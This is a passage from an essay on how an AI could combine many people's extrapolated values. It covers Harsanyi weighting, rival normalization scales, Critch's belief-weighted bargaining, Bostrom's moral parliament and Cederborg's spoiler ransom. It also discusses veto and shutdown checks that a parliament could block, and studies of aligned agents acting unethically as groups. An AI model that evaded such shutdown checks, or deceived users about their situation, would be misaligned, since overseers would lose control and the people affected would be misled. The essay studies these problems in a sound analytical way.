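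A believer in CEV might give up the first condition instead. The rule doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings if extrapolated people never have the awkward ones. For example, the neighbours' earlier rankings could not make majority voting go in a circle, because all three saw boats as a compromise and nobody ranked them last. Perhaps people who had grown up farther together would usually disagree in a similarly orderly way, but this is a hope that nobody has proved.

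Amartya Sen responded by asking for more information than rankings contain. He showed in 1970 that numerical utilities don't help on their own. Nothing fixes the size of Ben's numbers relative to Ana's, so Arrow's result still holds unless the AI also has a way to compare utilities between people. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen credits him with showing that whether consistent group preferences are possible depends on which comparisons between people one assumes.

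If the AI can compare one person's gain with another's loss, it can add up everyone's gains and losses and rank the options by the total. This ranking never goes in a circle, it respects unanimity, no one person dictates it, and how it orders wild and boats depends only on how much people value those two. If the AI can compare how well off people are, it can instead pick the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) finds limits to this escape from Arrow's theorem. Even an AI that could make both kinds of comparison would be left with rules that ignore a range of questions about who gets what. Comparisons still get the AI past the impossibility, so the next question is where they come from.

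### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considered how to rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which is the standard account of consistent choice under risk. The overall ranking obeys them too. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better for someone. The last condition is a form of the Pareto principle. It follows that the overall value of an outcome *x* has the form

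*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

where each *u* is one person's utility and each *a* is a positive weight.

A small example shows why individual utilities must be added. Suppose one plan gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and another gives Ana 0 and Ben 1. Tossing a coin between the plans gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. A third plan gives each of them 0.5 for certain. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the coin toss and the third plan, so by the Pareto condition the two are equally good overall. By expected utility theory, the overall value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the first two plans. The third plan therefore has that same value, with nothing added for treating Ana and Ben equally. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes and rules out everything except a weighted sum.

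People who care about equality for its own sake will doubt Harsanyi's conditions, and Greaves records several such doubts. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to requiring the overall ranking to obey expected utility theory. If giving the lake to Ana is as good overall as giving it to Ben, then under Harsanyi's conditions tossing a coin is no better than giving it straight to Ben. Most people would think the coin toss fairer. Arbital also suggested a coin toss for two friends who want different juice.

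Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that the theorem may be adding up the wrong thing. Its utilities come from people's preferences among gambles. If Ana accepts boats for certain instead of gambling on getting a wild lake, she may like boats quite well, or she may just hate gambling. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity, so the dispute is largely about words. If she is right, there may be no fact about which numerical scale measures Ana's well-being. An AI team would then have to choose a scale for her even before comparing her with anyone else.

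Even if one accepts all the conditions and all the numbers, the weights are still undetermined. None of the conditions involves comparing Ana's gain with Ben's, so weights of 1, 1,000 and 1 satisfy them as well as weights of 1, 1 and 1 do. Harsanyi's result can be written as an unweighted sum, but only by adjusting the size of each person's units, which amounts to choosing the weights. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

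Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. Such an observer would want the highest average utility. But to work out the average, the observer has to decide whether being Ana with a wild lake is better than being Ben with a farm, and by how much, so the argument depends on interpersonal comparisons that it doesn't provide. Requiring the rule to treat everyone alike, whatever their names, also fixes equal weights only after someone has put people's utilities into common units.

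Even an AI with perfect knowledge would need value judgments to find the right units. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights rest on facts or on value judgments depends on how much factual information about people is available. On that view, a complete readout of Ana's and Ben's brains might settle much of the question, and this is probably the best case for treating the weights as an engineering problem. But if the readout showed that some process is twice as active in Ben, somebody would still have to decide that this process, and not another one, is what makes a loss large. They would also have to decide how much say stronger preferences should get. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) mentions a "utility monster", whose preferences really are enormously stronger than everyone else's. One could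 know that for certain and still think it unfair to let the monster decide everything.

### Putting three people on one scale

Another approach builds the common scale from each person's own numbers. To see how much the method of building it matters, suppose the neighbours' extrapolated values had been different. Ana wants a wild lake and finds farmland and boats equally bad. Ben wants an income from the lake, and boats would pay better than crops. Cy loves boats but loves a wild lake very slightly more.

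| | Wild | Farmland | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cy | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

These numbers follow the zero-one rule, which sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. The wild lake has the higher total, 2.0 to 1.9.

The AI could instead give everyone's numbers the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, by dividing each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Ana's standard deviation is 0.47, so her preference for wild over boats grows from 1 to 2.12. Cy's is 0.45, so Cy's slight preference for wild grows from 0.1 to 0.22. Ben's is only 0.41, because he puts farmland halfway between the other two, so his preference for boats grows from 1 to 2.45. Boats win because Ben's 2.45 is more than Ana and Cy's combined 2.34 for the wild lake.

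Nobody's values changed, and the AI made no mistake about any of them. Two other scales are just as easy to compute. The numbers below show how strongly each person favors wild over boats, with a minus sign for someone who favors boats:

| Made equal for everyone | Ana | Cy | Ben | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (zero-one) | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | Wild |
| Standard deviation | 2.12 | 0.22 | −2.45 | −0.11 | Boats |
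| Best minus average | 1.5 | 0.27 | −2 | −0.23 | Boats |
| Average minus worst | 3 | 0.16 | −2 | 1.16 | Wild |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for a principled way to choose. They write mostly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh the theories against each other, but they think their arguments also bear on weighing people. Their standard is "equal say", the principle that no theory or person should get more influence just because of how the scale was built.

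The two methods that use averages fail this standard. Someone with the reverse of Ana's preferences would value farmland and boats at 1 each and a wild lake at 0. This person should have as much influence as Ana, but would get twice as much if the AI made "best minus average" equal for both people, and half as much if it made "average minus worst" equal.

The zero-one rule treats such opposites alike, but it favors anyone who sorts outcomes into only two classes. In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% to an absolutist theory that classes nearly every act as either permissible or forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On the zero-one scale, lying is as bad for the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are for the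 utilitarian one, so Sophie may not lie, even if her confidence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Equal variance reduces the advantage of having only two classes, which is also why Ana, who has one good outcome and two equally bad ones, lost influence relative to Ben.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument for equal variance. Treat each person's three numbers as the coordinates of a point in space. People who are indifferent between all the options lie on a straight line, and the further someone is from that line, the more say they have. On the zero-one scale Ana is 0.82 from the line and Ben is 0.71, so Ana has more say. If the AI moves everyone to the same distance, their variances become equal. But this assumes ordinary straight-line distance, and another measure of distance gives the zero-one rule instead. Their second argument adapts the idea of voting power and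 also leads to equal variance, provided that one counts how much each decision matters to the voter as well as the chance of deciding it. They conclude that equal variance is the best method of this kind. Someone who worked on the problem with them is less satisfied, and writes in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

Whichever judgment is right, "equal say" is a principle of fairness, and there are reasons to doubt it. It gives someone who is mildly fussy about everything as much influence as someone whose whole life revolves around the lake. Yudkowsky wanted strong wishes to count for more than weak ones, but a scale like this measures the strength of a wish only relative to the same person's other wishes.

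The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the council removes farmland because of a planning law. With only two options left, each person's preference for one over the other is stretched to fill the whole scale. Cy's slight preference for a wild lake now counts as much as Ana's strong one, and the wild lake wins by two to one on all four scales. Under equal variance, removing an option that had no chance of winning therefore changes the winner from boats to the wild lake. With two options, all four scales amount to majority voting, so the circle from the earlier table can return.

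Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method that rescales people for each separate decision leads to such circles. They recommend setting the scale once, over all the choices a person might ever face, and giving likelier choices more weight. They admit that humans would find this very hard. An AI with perfect knowledge of Ana wouldn't, but someone would have to tell it which imaginary choices to include and what probability to give each one. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no way of building the scale can respect unanimity, avoid a dictator and be independent of irrelevant options. Arrow's theorem showed that nearly the same demands are incompatible for rankings.

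### People who disagree about facts

So far the neighbours have agreed about what would happen to the lake, but people's beliefs differ as well as their values. Suppose someone proposes opening an old sluice gate, which would either restore a marsh, worth 1 to Ana and nothing to Ben, or dry out the lakebed for crops, worth 1 to Ben and nothing to Ana. Ana is 90% sure it would restore the marsh, and Ben is 90% sure it would dry out the lakebed. Leaving the gate shut is worth 0.6 to each. Both expect 0.9 from opening it, so both want it open, and by Harsanyi's Pareto condition the AI should open it. But they agree only because their beliefs differ. If they accepted the same odds, at least one would want the gate left shut, since Ana needs the chance of a marsh to be above 60% and Ben needs it to be below 40%.

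Mongin (2016), in a paper written in 1997, called this "spurious unanimity" and argued that it should not bind society. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. In 1995 Mongin had also proved that versions of Harsanyi's theorem for people with differing beliefs become impossibility results. Roughly, if a group's members disagree about the odds, its preferences can't both be consistent under risk and respect every unanimous wish.

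Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, kept the unanimity requirement and dropped the fixed weights. He asked what policy a machine must follow to be Pareto optimal for two people with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

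Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that no fixed weights can match this. If Alice's share of the weight is below a third, Bob always gets the cake. Between a third and two thirds, the robot always cuts it in half, and above two thirds Alice always gets it. Even at the points where the robot is indifferent, it can't give both of them 27. So a Pareto-optimal robot has to change the weights as it goes. It multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now counts nine times as much, so the robot gives her the cake. If she won three independent bets at those odds, she would count 729 times as much as Bob, leaving him with almost no influence.

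That seems harsh on Bob, but he wanted the bet because he expected to win. The cake is also an example of spurious unanimity. If we take the utilities at face value as comparable, the bet produces a total of 30 whatever color the cake is, while cutting it in half produces 40. So the robot can't both do what the two people want in advance and do what is better in total however things turn out. Critch's theorem describes what follows if we require the first, but it doesn't show that we should. It also doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a policy of serving Alice and ignoring Bob is Pareto optimal too.

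Extrapolation largely solves this problem, because people who know all the facts have none left to bet on. Once the AI has corrected everyone's beliefs, Ana and Ben use the same odds for the sluice gate and their false agreement disappears. Critch shows that when people share the same beliefs, his changing weights reduce to Harsanyi's fixed ones. The AI doesn't have to know everything for this to work, as long as all the extrapolated people use the same probabilities. But Norlin's advisor knows only what a particular person is capable of knowing, so disagreements about facts could survive under that version of extrapolation.

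Extrapolation takes the disagreement about facts out of the sum, but some of it moves into the decision to use extrapolation at all, because the people who decide whether to build such an AI haven't been extrapolated. Ana may support extrapolating everybody because she is sure that Ben will come to love the marsh once he understands it, while Ben may support it because he is sure that Ana will come to agree with him about food. Their agreement to extrapolate would then be spurious in the way Mongin describes. Similarly, two religions might both support CEV today because each expects an AI to discover that its own faith is true, and at least one of them would be wrong.

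### Who chooses the weights, and how much it matters

Once someone has supplied the weights and a common scale, the rest of the calculation is trivial, and economists have had the formula since 1955. To that extent, the third step of the argument holds. There was still some technical work to do, since Critch's result was new in 2017. He noted that the proof used only basic mathematics and took this as a sign of more easy results to find. But such results apply once people have starting weights. With a better brain scan or a faster computer, the AI team could work out exactly who would win under each scale, but it would still have to decide which scale to use.

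The AI could ask the extrapolated neighbours which scale is fair, but if they disagree, it needs weights to combine their opinions about weights. The team also can't avoid the question by declining to choose, because developers who train one model on many people's ratings are already using some set of weights, whether or not they discussed it.

The choice of scale is first a normative question, since a conscientious AI team would want to know which scale to propose even if the neighbours hadn't agreed on anything. It soon becomes political too, because perfect knowledge of everyone's values lets everyone see who gains from each scale. Ana and Cy will favour the zero-one rule because it benefits them, and Ben will favour equal variance for the same reason.

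A defender of the four-step argument can reply that none of this matters much, because the AI needs a decent rule, and the theorems rule out only a perfect one. People have long lived with imperfect voting systems. Many choices also come out the same under any sensible rule. With the neighbours' original values, boats win on all four scales, and on the zero-one scale Ben would need more than 1.75 times the weight of each neighbour to get his farmland. All the rules respect unanimity, so if nobody wants an AI to turn people into paperclips, none of them will select that outcome. When the zero-one rule and equal variance gave different results for the lake, the margin was small both times. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for a modest aim of this kind, suggesting that a common scale might still help people reach an equitable agreement even if there is no fact about how one person's utility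 compares with another's.

This reply works well for cases like the lake, but it is weaker when people seem to have vastly different amounts at stake. The choice of scale can then change the answer completely, as it did when a one-in-a-hundred-million belief stopped Sophie from saving her family. The reply is also weaker for an AI that makes permanent decisions, whereas voters who dislike an election result can try again in a few years. Someone also has to judge which imperfections people should accept, which is itself a question of fairness, though probably an easier one than finding the correct weights. The reply therefore gives much more support to the view that the problem left after the one-person solution is small than to the view that it is only political. Ben might also ask why the neighbours should add anything up at all when they could bargain instead, since he would lose the lake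 by 0.1 on a scale he never accepted.

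## Bargaining, separate domains and one AI for each person

If the neighbours bargained, nobody would have to decide how much of Ana's loss equals one unit of Ben's gain. They might avoid a joint decision if an AI could give each of them a separate lake, or if each had their own AI. Like the weighted sum, these three designs start from perfect knowledge of people's values, but they don't add those values together.

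### A parliament of delegates

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, described how a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true could decide what to do by imagining a bargain between the theories. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote, and the person follows the result. Someone who gives egoism a 90% probability and utilitarianism 10% would mostly live selfishly. But they might still donate part of their income to preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other questions to get that. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord, called the parliament a kind of metaphor and admitted that it was somewhat under-determined.

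A bloc with 51% of the delegates could win every vote and would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if chance settles each vote, so that an action with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of happening. Every vote then has some value, and even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority concessions in exchange for its votes. The delegates don't know that the parliament actually always takes the action with the most votes.

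Arbital suggests the same model for CEV, with people's extrapolated delegates in place of moral theories. This would provide a way to apply Yudkowsky's rule that a strong wish of 10% of humanity can cancel a weak wish of 60%. In Arbital's example, vegans could protect animals without seizing control of the AI. Most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that cared enough could concentrate its limited influence on that one decision and win.

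### What each side gets if talks fail

Bargaining theory describes a negotiation by the possible deals and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The theory's best-known rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of everybody's gains over the disagreement point. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory to Bostrom's original problem.

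Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing the lake between marsh and farmland, and each values their share in proportion to its size, from 0 for none to 1 for all. If both get nothing when talks fail, Nash's rule gives them half each, since 0.5 × 0.5 is larger than the product of their values for any other division. If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by three, the product for every division triples, so half each still gives the largest product. Bargaining therefore avoids the weighted sum's problem of scale.

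Suppose instead that Ben can switch on the pumps without anyone's consent, which would give him farmland worth 0.6 and leave Ana with nothing. The rule now maximizes Ana's share times the amount by which Ben's share exceeds 0.6, which gives Ben 0.8 and Ana 0.2. The split changed even though their preferences did not, because the AI was told, or assumed, something different about what happens without a deal.

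Under the trick in Bostrom's parliament, delegates who can't make a deal each vote for their own favorite and expect chance to pick one, as if a randomly chosen person became dictator. With the neighbours' original values, this lottery is worth 0.47 to Ana, 0.4 to Ben and 0.43 to Cy. Boats are worth only 0.4 to Ana and 0.2 to Ben, so both would refuse them, although boats had the highest total when the AI added up utilities. To get boats, Cy would have to offer something in return, such as support on a different decision that matters more to Ana and Ben.

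Other disagreement points are possible. If the AI does nothing until everyone agrees, no one can threaten anybody with a worse world, but one person who can't bear other people's happiness can block every improvement. If the AI starts from the power people already have, Ben's pumps count as bargaining power. A commenter on Arbital's article leans towards this last option, asking why, if the aim is to prevent conflict, the AI shouldn't give each person just enough influence to remove their incentive to defect. He points out that equal votes would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Starting from existing power may well be the arrangement that powerful people would accept most readily, but it would be hard to defend to Ana as fair.

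### A ransom for one percent

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found a disastrous flaw in the random-dictator disagreement point. His thought experiment assumes that the one-person problem is fully solved, so every delegate represents their person perfectly. It also includes some spoilers, people who want, for its own sake, an outcome that is terrible for others.

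Suppose spoilers are 1% of the population and want to create hell for everyone but themselves. Everyone else values heaven at +1, nothing at all at 0, and hell at −100. Without a deal, the others expect a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

They would therefore accept any deal worth more than −0.01. That includes letting the spoilers use the entire future as they like, provided they hurt nobody, because this is worth 0. That is the most the spoilers could extract, and how much they got would depend on how the delegates bargained.

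Making spoilers rarer doesn't remove the problem. If their share of the population is *s*, the others will give up everything once hell is more than (1 − *s*)/*s* times as bad as heaven is good. This threshold is 99 times if spoilers are 1% of the population and 999,999 times if they are one person in a million. Cederborg argues that a sufficiently clever AI can always think of a hell bad enough to pass the threshold, however small *s* is.

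In his own, grimmer version, a tiny number of fanatics believe that all heretics deserve punishment. They would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. Suppose they are one in a million and the maximum punishment is worth −1 trillion to a heretic. The imagined lottery is then worth about −1 million to each heretic, so heretics would prefer a certain punishment worth −900,000. The fanatics would prefer it too if they think it is, say, half as satisfying as the maximum, because half is far more than a one-in-a-million chance of the whole. Delegates who do their jobs properly on both sides therefore all vote for the lesser punishment.

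This is especially perverse because nobody was ever in danger of the maximum punishment. The parliament takes the action with the most votes, and one person in a million could not have won. The heretics suffer to avoid a lottery that never takes place, because their delegates are instructed to act as if it will. Removing that instruction would remove the threat, but Cederborg notes that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything it liked to everyone else.

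In a note he added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this criticism was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the disagreement point in negotiations. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, though he thought people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try it anyway. He did not give up the idea of extrapolating everyone's volition.

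This thought experiment tests the four-step argument directly. It assumes a perfect one-person solution, and everybody might have agreed beforehand to use the parliament, yet the result could still have been far worse than extinction. According to Cederborg, the design had been on Arbital since 2016. Political agreement would not have revealed the flaw. Finding such flaws is technical work by the definition used here, because it produces knowledge of how to specify a system. Deciding which disagreement point should replace the lottery is mostly a normative problem, because each candidate favors somebody.

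### Wishes that refer to other people

Cederborg traces the disaster to how the AI adopts wishes about a particular person, whom he calls Steve. Billions of other people decide which wishes about Steve the AI takes into account, and Steve has no meaningful say. Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a wish about Steve unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same protection applies to everyone. The fanatics can then no longer threaten anyone, because their wish to punish heretics is excluded from the negotiation.

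Cederborg says that almost any common-sense reading of the rule is enough to prevent the disaster. That seems right for torture, but it is less clear what the rule means for the lake. Ana's wish that nobody farm the lakebed sounds like a wish about Ben, who would not approve of it, while Ben's wish to drain the lake sounds like a wish about water. Read literally, the rule blocks Ana's wish and leaves Ben free to destroy what she loves. She could rephrase her wish to mention only birds, but then the rule's effect would depend on wording. An AI team would have to decide when a wish is really about another person, which amounts to deciding how far each person's freedom extends.

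He also draws a wider conclusion about any AI that does what a group wants, which he calls a "Group AI". The term covers every version of CEV as well as an AI that follows majority votes. He argues that a group and a person are completely different types of thing, so nobody should be surprised if serving the group is bad for the people in it. From Steve's point of view, launching a Group AI is an extreme risk even if the designers make no mistakes. If this is right, Robert Miles was wrong to think that adding more people changes the problem only in degree.

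One answer is that Steve can protect himself in a parliament the way the vegans protect animals. He cares enormously about what happens to him and most strangers hardly care, so he can use all his influence on that issue and win easily. This stops working if some people care intensely about hurting him, as they do in Cederborg's example.

Cederborg has identified a real danger, but it comes from the combination of hostile wishes and a bad disagreement point. A group with neither might serve Steve well.

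Yudkowsky answered a similar worry in 2004, when Christian Rovner asked whether 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, so a programmer who writes one in is imposing a personal view on humankind. He guessed that whatever system humanity chose next would include a bill of rights, but said that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. By this reasoning, Cederborg's rule is another right that programmers would be writing in advance. The reply is less convincing now, because getting three rights out of ten wrong looks tolerable compared with a design that could give fanatics control of the future.

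As a further safeguard in Yudkowsky's original paper, the AI is supposed to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions favor it. But if the parliament makes that decision too, the spoilers can use the same threat to prevent either.

A reviewer of Cederborg's post thought a smaller example would have made the point more clearly, and suggested one with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. If each of the other four values cake for everyone at 1 and a severe spanking at −5, the lottery is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 to each of them, so they would give the sadist all the cake to avoid it. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence would have goals nearly as clean and analyzable as this parliament's. That may be so, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone could build the design, and it doesn't make the design safer.

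### When most people are the problem

Spoilers are a small minority with too much influence. Yudkowsky also worried about a majority with bad values, which Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of people, however well the AI extrapolates them, would accept a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. In a parliament, the artificial people would have no delegates because they don't exist yet, and the 90% would enjoy being god-emperors so much that even a strong objection from the remaining 10% could not outweigh their preference.

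In 2004 Yudkowsky called a similar outcome a real possibility and refused to rule it out by design. He thought that programmers who adjusted the result until they liked it would have taken over the world. He allowed them to shut the process down but not to steer it. They could also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try a different way of extrapolating, but he thought the limit should be about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

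Arbital's article proposes a more elaborate check:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. It deletes any worry an extrapolated person has about the coming check, so that the check doesn't influence what people want.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can approve or reject the first result but can't edit it. They have to judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without asking whether they would prefer the fallback.
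3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this result as well, and if they reject it the AI shuts down safely.

The votes have only three possible outcomes, so the check stays within Yudkowsky's 1.6 bits. It would also help against Cederborg's fanatics, because contributors would presumably reject an outcome full of torment, and the fallback excludes people who want to torment others.

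The drawback is that only contributors get a veto. Yudkowsky argued in a 2004 paper that AI programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Under the check, a rich donor might have a large share in the veto, while a subsistence farmer would have none.

Arbital defends this by imagining Alice, who contributed nothing and demands that the AI include the part of her that would seize power if it could. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, the contributors can unilaterally leave that part out, and if it isn't, Alice has no grounds for complaint. This is a good answer to Alice, but not to a farmer who would gladly include everybody and who loses the future she wanted because the contributors found it horrible. Their veto isn't limited to selfish outcomes. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and that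 even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Extrapolated contributors should be less parochial, but they would still judge everyone else by their own values.

Arbital also argues that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. This argument is persuasive when refusing leaves everyone else no worse off, but less so if the project is already the only one able to build such an AI, because its refusal then decides the matter for everyone.

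The selfish-majority problem is a normative question about when a minority may overrule a majority for the sake of beings who have no vote. More engineering would not solve it, and neither would more agreement, since 90% of people already agree.

### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy would avoid the conflict by giving each person their own simulated universe. An AI would build it to fit an accurate account of that person's values and adjust it as the person changed. People could enter as software copies of themselves, or robots could look after their bodies while they experienced the simulation. Ana would get an untouched lake and Ben would get rich farmland, and neither would have to give anything up. The other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness, so a user could be a king or a villain without harming anyone real. People could also visit each other's universes, or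 share one if they accepted a common set of values, with a "divorce" option if that went badly.

He claims that this is strictly better for everyone except those who value other people getting less of what they want. The exception matters because those people have a reason to spoil the arrangement. Yampolskiy accepts that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical computers that run them. Defending the computers is a technical problem, and he expects it to be easier once most people have moved out of the physical world.

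Many people who wish nobody harm also have wishes about things outside their own universe. Ana might want the real lake to stay wild even if she never sees it again, so a perfect copy would not satisfy her. She might also object to what Ben does in his universe if his characters turn out to be conscious. A grandmother might want her grandchildren to keep her religion, and simulating obedient grandchildren would not give her that. Yampolskiy's design can satisfy such people only by deceiving them or changing what they want, and he suggests that users should probably forget they are in a simulation. But deceiving someone does not serve their values if their extrapolated self would object to being fooled.

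Separate universes also need shared resources, and Yampolskiy lists how the AI that runs the physical world allocates them as an area of concern. Computing power is easier to divide than a lake, since people can split it into equal parts that are equally useful. If there is enough for everybody to live as they please, the exact shares may not matter much. A commenter on Arbital's article accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives, but points out that many people care about what happens in the world as a whole. Satisfying each of these wishes about the world takes resources and leaves less for the others, however large the total.

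Yudkowsky had considered individual arrangements in 2004 and rejected them as a starting point because they would be a "one-way hatch". If an AI began with a collective decision, humanity could still choose to give everyone a separate domain, but if it began with separate domains, nobody would have the authority to change the rules that divide people up and govern how they interact. Any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

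For example, someone would have to settle in advance who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky would leave it to the collective decision whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He was especially concerned about infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own volition might turn the infant into something very strange while the parents watched helplessly. He said he wasn't sure about any of this, and that he is wrong to start with a collective arrangement if libertarians are right that nobody may ever affect another person without consent.

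His argument is good as far as it goes, but starting with a collective may also be irreversible. A selfish majority might never vote to let the minority leave, and Yudkowsky conceded that such a majority might disenfranchise everyone else. In Cederborg's parliament, the delegates could commit everybody to a punishment with no way out. Separate domains at least limit what most people can do to each other while humanity decides. Which starting point seems safer depends on whether one worries more about badly drawn boundaries or about harm from other people. Better engineering could make either kind of mistake easier to reverse, but choosing the boundaries is a normative problem, and persuading people who want to control how others live to accept them is a political one.

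### An AI for each person

The least centralized design gives Ana, Ben and Cy an AI each, and leaves the AIs to deal with one another. In their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as ARCHES, Andrew Critch and David Krueger divide the problem of handing tasks to AI systems by the number of people and the number of AIs involved:

| | One AI | Several AIs |
|---|---|---|
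| One person | Ana's AI looks after her garden | Ana's AIs run her garden, her accounts and her boat |
| Several people | One AI decides what to do with the lake | Each neighbour's AI acts on the lake |

The one-person solution involves one person and one AI. CEV adds more people but keeps a single AI, while an AI for each person adds more of both. Someone who says that the rest of alignment is politics has to show that neither adding people nor adding AIs creates new technical problems.

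Even AIs that serve their owners flawlessly can leave every owner worse off. Suppose each of the three households can take extra water from the lake. Doing so benefits that household by 3, but the lower water level harms every household by 2, including the one that took the water. Taking extra water leaves Ana 1 better off whatever the others do, so her AI takes it, and the other two AIs do the same for the same reason. Each household gains 3 and loses 6, and ends up 3 worse off than if nobody had taken any.

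In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) generalizes this, arguing that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily an aligned group. He cites several recent experiments. De Marzo and colleagues counted an AI agent as aligned when it followed its own default opinion, and found that conformity could push a whole population to the opposite opinion. Shen and colleagues built organizations out of models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organizations achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions were worse by ethical criteria. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter their collective decision.

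These results are suggestive, but as Großmann acknowledges, the studies use "aligned" in different senses, and none showed that its agents were fully aligned to begin with. Some of the failures may therefore come from defects in individual agents that appeared only when the agents interacted. The water example avoids this problem by assuming perfect alignment, but it shows only that such failures are possible, not how common they would be.

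Faithful AIs would also notice that all three owners would rather all leave the water alone than all take it, so the AIs would have good reason to look for an agreement that each can check and enforce. Such an agreement poses the technical problem of how AIs could verify each other's promises and the political problem of getting Ben to accept limits on what his AI may do. Großmann replies to proposals for aligning whole groups that the same difficulty returns when the group meets other groups, institutions and changing incentives. This shows that people would have to keep doing the work at each level, but not that the work is especially hard.

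He also describes a kind of harm that can occur without any conflict between the AIs. Many institutions rely on the time and effort it takes to use them. A council that asks for comments on the lake might expect fifty letters. If each neighbour's AI can send ten thousand well-argued ones, all honest and in its owner's interest, the council can no longer tell what people think. The council could change its procedures, but that is mainly a task for institutions rather than AI engineers.

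Ryan Carey's debate would have AIs aligned to randomly selected people follow a procedure instead of competing. Asking those people whether the debate represented them would reveal a delegate that misunderstood Ben or gave way too easily. It would not reveal Cederborg's flaw, because the heretics' delegates represent them perfectly and get them the best deal the rules allow. To detect that flaw, the people would also have to judge the outcome, and the designers would have to specify what happens if they reject it, which again means choosing a disagreement point.

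Random selection helps when spoilers are very rare. If they are one in a million, a sample of 1,000 people has only about a 0.1% chance of including any. But if they are 1% of the population, even a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,000 is almost certain to. The designers could screen out spoilers beforehand, but they would need a rule for whom to exclude, and people who feared exclusion would have a reason to fight over that rule.

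## What trials with many people's values have found

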